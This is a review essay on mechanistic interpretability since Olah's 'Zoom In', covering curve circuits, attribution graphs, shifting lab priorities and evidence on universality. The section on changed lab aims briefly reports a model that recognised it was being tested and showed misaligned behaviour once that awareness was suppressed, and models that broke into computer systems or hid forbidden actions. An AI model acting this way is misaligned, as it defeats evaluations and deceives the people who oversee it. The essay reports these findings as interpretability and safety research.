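One of the essay's motifs, superposition, now looks doubtful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the car circuit that had introduced it. He and Olah had thought that spreading the car feature over dog neurons stored it for later neurons to read back out. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination, and he never saw a second circuit of the same kind. This doesn't refute superposition in other networks, but it shows that people can read a circuit's weights correctly and still misinterpret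 the circuit. The connections into the dog neurons were there, but the claim that they stored the car feature depended on the connections leading out.

### Building the curve circuit by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) ran the strongest early test of the circuits claim in *Curve Circuits*. They built artificial curve detectors based on their own account of the mechanism, in which edge detectors feed detectors for line fragments, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the full curve detectors. A small computer program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters. One author chose the values without looking at the original network.

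They then showed both versions synthetic curves. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They were worse with colours and textures, which the natural neurons handle well.

A working copy can't prove that InceptionV1 detects curves only in this way. The trouble with colour and texture suggests that the copy lacked part of the natural mechanism, and agreement on synthetic curves is weak evidence of how much that part contributes on photographs.

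### The objection from residual networks

InceptionV1 is a fairly old design. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, can have a great many layers. Soon after the essay appeared, a sceptical reader argued that the success of residual networks counts against the essay's claims. If each of a hundred layers changes the data only slightly, the network seems to adjust its input gradually, and it may contain nothing like wheel and window detectors that combine into a car detector.

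Olah and colleagues had already reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (which respond where fine detail borders coarse detail) in ResNetV2-50, a residual network. This shows that some familiar, simple features also appear in the newer design, but not that the circuits between them do.

The layers add their outputs to a running total, so one can also calculate how strongly a feature written by any layer drives a feature in any later layer. A network whose layers make gradual adjustments can therefore still have readable parts. However, the number of possible connections is vast, because a feature can connect to features in every later layer.

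Cammarata's recent work is also evidence against the objection. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% were in the new version.

### Circuits in language models

The transformer, the design behind current language models, is also a residual network. It has a component called attention, which sets how much information passes from one word to another. Because these amounts depend on the input text, circuits are much harder to read from the weights alone.

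In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers in its Transformer Circuits Thread that dealt with this by explaining one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers train a dictionary of features to imitate the model's neuron layers. For a single prompt, they then hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is called an attribution graph.

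*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer to Sacramento.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since it holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, and anything the dictionary fails to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error. An attribution graph also covers only the model's processing of a single prompt, which is narrower than the curve circuit in "Zoom In", a description of what InceptionV1 does with every image.

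In Anthropic's May 2026 updates, Goel, Kauvar and Turner returned to connections that hold across prompts. They calculated the weights between features in different layers and adjusted them for how often the two features are active together. They then asked whether these connections help predict which features steer the model, meaning that strengthening or weakening the feature changes the model's answer.

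The first example from Goel and colleagues has two features that both respond to the word "green" and make green-related words more likely. When the researchers weakened feature B, the model's answer about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Weakening feature A did not change it. The connections explain the difference, because A leads mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. The researchers therefore predicted that weakening A would change the answer if they asked for the code for green. When they tried this, the model gave the code for blue.

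A broader test gave a more modest result. Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. So the connections carry information about what a feature does, but the sample is small and even the best score is closer to chance than to perfect.

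### Is a circuit explanation faithful, and is it the only one?

Evidence for circuit explanations of this kind usually comes from interventions, but more than one explanation can fit the results. Suppose an output neuron fires whenever its input exceeds 0.5, and two earlier neurons each send it a 1. The output neuron still fires if either one is removed. A search for the smallest circuit that preserves this behaviour could therefore return either neuron alone, even though the full network uses both.

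*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state rival hypotheses about the computation, test their finding against them and report how uncertain they are about the choice. In the example, they would have to report that removing one neuron at a time can't distinguish the two circuits. The paper cites brain imaging as a warning, because different groups in that field reached different results from the same data and research question.

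Another approach is to train networks with fewer connections. Voss and colleagues mentioned this idea in 2021 but considered it speculative that lessons from sparse networks would apply to ordinary ones. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, they could prune the network to a circuit small enough to read in full. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

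Cammarata thinks ordinary language models may need less untangling than this. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If these findings hold up, researchers could study the weights between neurons directly, as the essay did, without training a dictionary first. However, the 90% estimate covers only the neurons and doesn't measure how many of the connections between them anyone can explain.

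### Why two laboratories changed their aims

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) raised the possibility of "completely reverse engineering" neural networks if their neurons and circuits proved meaningful. Two leading interpretability teams have since stopped treating this as their main goal.

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and their co-workers announced the first change in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by what ambitious reverse-engineering had achieved, both in their own work and in other people's. Features may spread across several layers as well as several neurons. Dictionaries leave a persistent error. When researchers remove a component, other parts of the model partly compensate, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also work through long chains of reasoning and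 use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is a shrinking part of what researchers need to explain. The team saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough for the most capable systems. Nanda expresses a similar view in an 80,000 Hours interview, where Wiblin reports that he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The team's main example of what to do instead came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at noticing when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They needed very little understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this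 simple method.

Google DeepMind kept much of the older work. The team still uses dictionaries to discover things nobody thought to look for, and values closely studying why a model behaved as it did. It calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't say that others should abandon it.

Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Some models have also broken into real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. The team still does basic research on how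 models think and generalise, but Lindsey describes this research as working at several levels of abstraction, whereas the old programme aimed to break a network into parts and explain how they interact.

"Zoom In" asked researchers to judge explanations by whether they are true as well as whether they are useful. Usefulness has since become a more important standard again. Google DeepMind would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with practical tasks. Those tasks include some tests of understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do, which is close to the essay's own test of editing a circuit's weights.

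Critics still fear that research aimed at understanding will lose out. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals has to compete with simpler methods that have less overhead, so the research that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it explained anything. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it. The critics have a point about circuits. The hand-built curve detectors would fail a test of usefulness, since InceptionV1 already had better ones, yet they remain some of the best evidence that anyone has understood part of a network.

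## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

The essay's third claim is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks of different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and the residual network ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not done enough work comparing networks, and they could not tell whether most features recur across networks or only simple visual ones like these.

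Olah and colleagues considered the correlated neurons from earlier experiments suggestive but not decisive. One network might have a detector for fur texture where another has a detector for dog bodies. Both would fire on most photographs of dogs, but only the fur detector would fire on a fur rug. Researchers would therefore have to establish what a feature responds to, then show that this feature, rather than a correlated one, forms in many networks. To show that circuits recur, they would also have to find matching features over several layers, connected by the same pattern of weights.

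The hoped-for periodic table of features depends on this claim, but circuits research could continue without it, because people can understand a circuit in one network whether or not other networks contain it. If the claim were false, researchers might study only a few important networks, just as biologists might study the cells of only a few important species if every species had completely different organelles. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between networks and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

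### High-low frequency detectors

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, carried out much of this programme for one feature. In mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, they found fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side of a small region and coarse detail (low spatial frequency) on the other. One of them responds strongly to photographs of a hummingbird's head feathers and a microphone's latticework, each against a blurry background. It also fires where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so it does not respond only to the edges of objects. Tests with artificial patterns showed that each neuron prefers a limited range of orientations and that together the neurons cover all 360 degrees.

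The weights explain how the detectors work. The strongest inputs to all of them come from the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer. One group responds to fine texture in any orientation and the other to coarse texture. Suppose a detector looks for fine detail on the left and coarse detail on the right. In simplified form, its weights might be:

| Input | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
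| Fine-texture group | +1 | −1 |
| Coarse-texture group | −1 | +1 |

If the image has fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right, each group contributes 1 and the sum is 2. If fine texture covers both sides, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. If the two textures swap sides, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. Neither group of inputs has a preferred orientation, so the detector's orientation comes entirely from the arrangement of the weights. The next layer uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

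Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, they found candidates for three orientations. They also examined the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a slim version of ResNetV2-50, and in each case found a fine-texture part and a coarse-texture part with nearly opposite weights. This division can't be explained by the bottleneck in InceptionV1, which passes the signal through a few neurons just before mixed3a, because the same division appeared in networks without that bottleneck.

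This is much better evidence than a correlation because it covers both what the neurons respond to and how the networks build them. But all of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and the feature is in an early layer. Networks may still have the same features for simple textures but different ones for objects such as dogs.

### Similar neurons in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues also asked whether brains might learn the same features. They wrote that using artificial networks to predict a feature unknown to biologists, and then finding it in brains, would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

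*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran et al., 2026) described neurons that resemble them. The team showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. Overnight, they fitted convolutional networks to the recordings to predict each neuron's response to any image. They then used the fitted model to create the image that should excite a given neuron most, plus 20 images that should each reach at least 85% of that response while differing from one another as much as possible. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons.

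For many neurons, one part of the field of view contained the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part contained different crops of a single texture. To test this description, the team built new images from a fixed pattern and a shifting texture, and compared them with images that contained shifting texture throughout.

| Finding | Result | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the 20 varied images, relative to the most exciting image | 75% | live mice |
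| Response to two-part images, relative to the varied images | 86% | live mice |
| Response to texture throughout, relative to the varied images | 31% | live mice |
| Neurons that prefer finer detail in the shifting part than in the fixed part | about 77% | fitted model |
| Neurons whose preferred striped image contains an object boundary | 99.1% | fitted model |

For the last test, the team took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with stripes of various widths and angles. For 39.2% of neurons, the preferred image had a boundary marked only by a difference in stripe width, and for 21.6%, only by a difference in angle. Simulations of the classical cell types in this part of the brain mostly preferred uniform stripes.

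In their discussion, Ding and colleagues cite the Distill article and describe its detectors as a close parallel. The likeness is only partial, because InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine texture in general, whereas the mouse neurons are more selective. When the team swapped in a texture made for a different neuron, the response of live neurons fell to 74%. The fixed part also responds to a particular pattern, not just coarse detail.

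The evidence is weakest for the neurons' preference for finer detail on one side, the property that gives high-low frequency detectors their name. The live recordings confirm that the neurons treat two parts of their view differently, but the team tested that preference only in the fitted model. The model is a convolutional network trained with ImageNet photographs, as is AlexNet, which also has high-low frequency detectors. The preference could therefore come from the model rather than the mouse. Recording from live mice while varying the fineness of detail on each side would be a more convincing test.

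No one predicted these neurons from an image classifier either, which was the hope expressed in the essay. The team found them through a general search of mouse recordings. The team knew of the earlier research, since Olah and colleagues thank one team member, Sophia Sanborn, for discussing links with neuroscience. But the search method assumed nothing about fine and coarse detail, so the resemblance is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. The finding is good evidence that brains and image networks can arrive at related solutions, though it doesn't meet the essay's test.

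### The same method with different features

Networks are easier to compare on small mathematical tasks, because researchers can work out nearly everything a network does. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used such tasks to separate two versions of the claim. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

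Two networks can use the same method for addition modulo 12, the arithmetic of a clock face, but represent the numbers with different angles. Each network turns the numbers into angles, adds the angles and turns the result back into a number. If one network uses steps of 30 degrees, 2 becomes 60 degrees and 3 becomes 90. They add up to 150 degrees, which is the angle for 5. If the other uses steps of 150 degrees, 2 becomes 300 degrees and 3 becomes 450, which is the same angle as 90. The total is 390 degrees, or 30 after a full turn, which is this network's angle for 5.

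Both networks use the same method and get the same answer, but their features differ. A neuron that fires for angles within 30 degrees of zero responds to 11, 0 and 1 in the 30-degree network, but to 5, 0 and 7 in the 150-degree network. A catalogue of one network's neurons would therefore be useless for the other, although an understanding of the method would carry over.

Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in a wider family of tasks. In one, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They found that networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the matrices and read off the answer. There are several basic ways to turn rearrangements into matrices, and these correspond to the different angle steps. The simplest records only whether a rearrangement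 takes an even or an odd number of swaps.

Across seven such tasks and two network designs, every network used the general method, but networks learned different matrices depending on the random numbers at the start of training. Over 50 runs of the five-object task, most networks learned two kinds of matrix, though not always the same two, and some learned more. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence favours weak universality and counts against the strong form. They still thought there might be a periodic table of the features available to networks, with each network using a selection of them.

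*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raised a more serious difficulty, because its networks seemed to differ in method as well. Some added angles, as above, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Others appeared to use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On the 30-degree circle, the midpoints for 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both lie in the direction of 75 degrees. The midpoint for 8 + 9, which also gives 5, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each possible answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint.

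The Pizza algorithm fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different steps. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three. Its outputs were more confident for numbers close together, as expected from the algorithm. Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its attention. Networks with fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, while those that could learn their attention tended to learn Clock.

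In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues replied in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They grouped all the neurons that use the same step and studied each group as a whole. In trained models from Zhong's code repository, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc in the Clock and Pizza networks. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both. Comparisons across hundreds of further networks gave similar results. One other design produced a doughnut-shaped surface, but the disc is a flattened version of that surface.

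An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), showed that relabeling the numbers to undo the choice of step makes neurons from different networks look alike. In the clock example, multiplying every number by 5, modulo 12, turns 5, 0 and 7 into 1, 0 and 11, so the neuron from the 150-degree network matches its counterpart.

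The reply removes an apparent counterexample to weak universality, at least for modular addition, the only task it covers. The networks still count against the strong form, because they use different steps and their neurons match only after someone has worked out the method and relabelled the inputs.

### Language models

The best-known recurring circuit in language models involves induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises the probability of "Dalloway". Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in 2022, and other researchers now treat them as a standard example of a universal component.

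Individual neurons recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks this similar should be about the most likely to learn the same neurons. They ran 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) through the models and looked for pairs of neurons in different copies that fired on the same text. They counted a neuron as universal if its correlation with its counterparts exceeded a chance baseline, measured with random mixtures of neurons, by more than 0.5, a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary.

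By this measure, 1.23% of neurons were universal in the medium-sized GPT-2, 4.16% in the small one, and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Most of these neurons had a clear meaning. Some fired on words beginning with a particular letter, one fired after a comma, and another fired in medical text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the universality claim to guide their search, looking first at whatever recurs across networks.

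The low percentages are strong evidence against a catalogue of neurons but weaker evidence against a catalogue of features, because two models might represent the same feature in different mixtures of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. Sparse autoencoders could in principle find such features, but their dictionaries vary between training runs even on a single model, so a disagreement between two models' dictionaries may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. One way around this is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary, on the activations of both models together.

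*Understanding AI from the Inside* finds support for weak universality in the attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. It finds less support for the strong form, because the evidence is usually a score of how similar two models' activations are overall.

### Do better models become more alike?

Much of the recent argument about these scores concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They suggested that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality, even if one model handles images and another handles text. One way to test this uses a set of captioned photographs. For a given photograph, researchers find the ten others with the closest activations in an image model. They then find the ten captions closest to that photograph's caption in a language model, and count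 how many belong to the ten photographs already found. Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can inflate such scores. On global measures, wider layers look more similar by chance when the sample is small. Researchers also often report only the best match between layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to compare. To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the data so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence on global measures then largely disappeared. The models' lists of nearest neighbours still overlapped, but their distances to those neighbours did not agree.

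*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. The hypothesis claims a very strong kind of agreement, but its evidence is neighbour overlap, which tests a much weaker kind.

Neighbour overlap is also a poor guide to whether different networks learn the same features and circuits. In the 30-degree network, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 11, while in the 150-degree network they are 5 and 7, so the overlap is zero even though both networks use the same method. Conversely, two image networks could group the same photographs of dogs together using different features, one using fur and the other body shape.

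*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) comes closer to comparing features. It splits the representations of 162 image models into interpretable dimensions and measures how consistently each one appears across models. Many dimensions recurred, and no single factor, whether architecture, training objective or data, explained why. The shared dimensions were also better than the others at predicting people's similarity judgements and the activity of neurons in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects. However, a family of models from a project called Taskonomy shared few dimensions with the rest. How far artificial networks correspond to brains "remains controversial", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

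*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions the assumption that all good models are converging on one best representation. Under that assumption, differences between models look like noise. The paper distinguishes representations that every well-trained system shares from those that only some share. Modular addition is a small example of the second kind, since two networks that happen to use the same step share features that a third network lacks.
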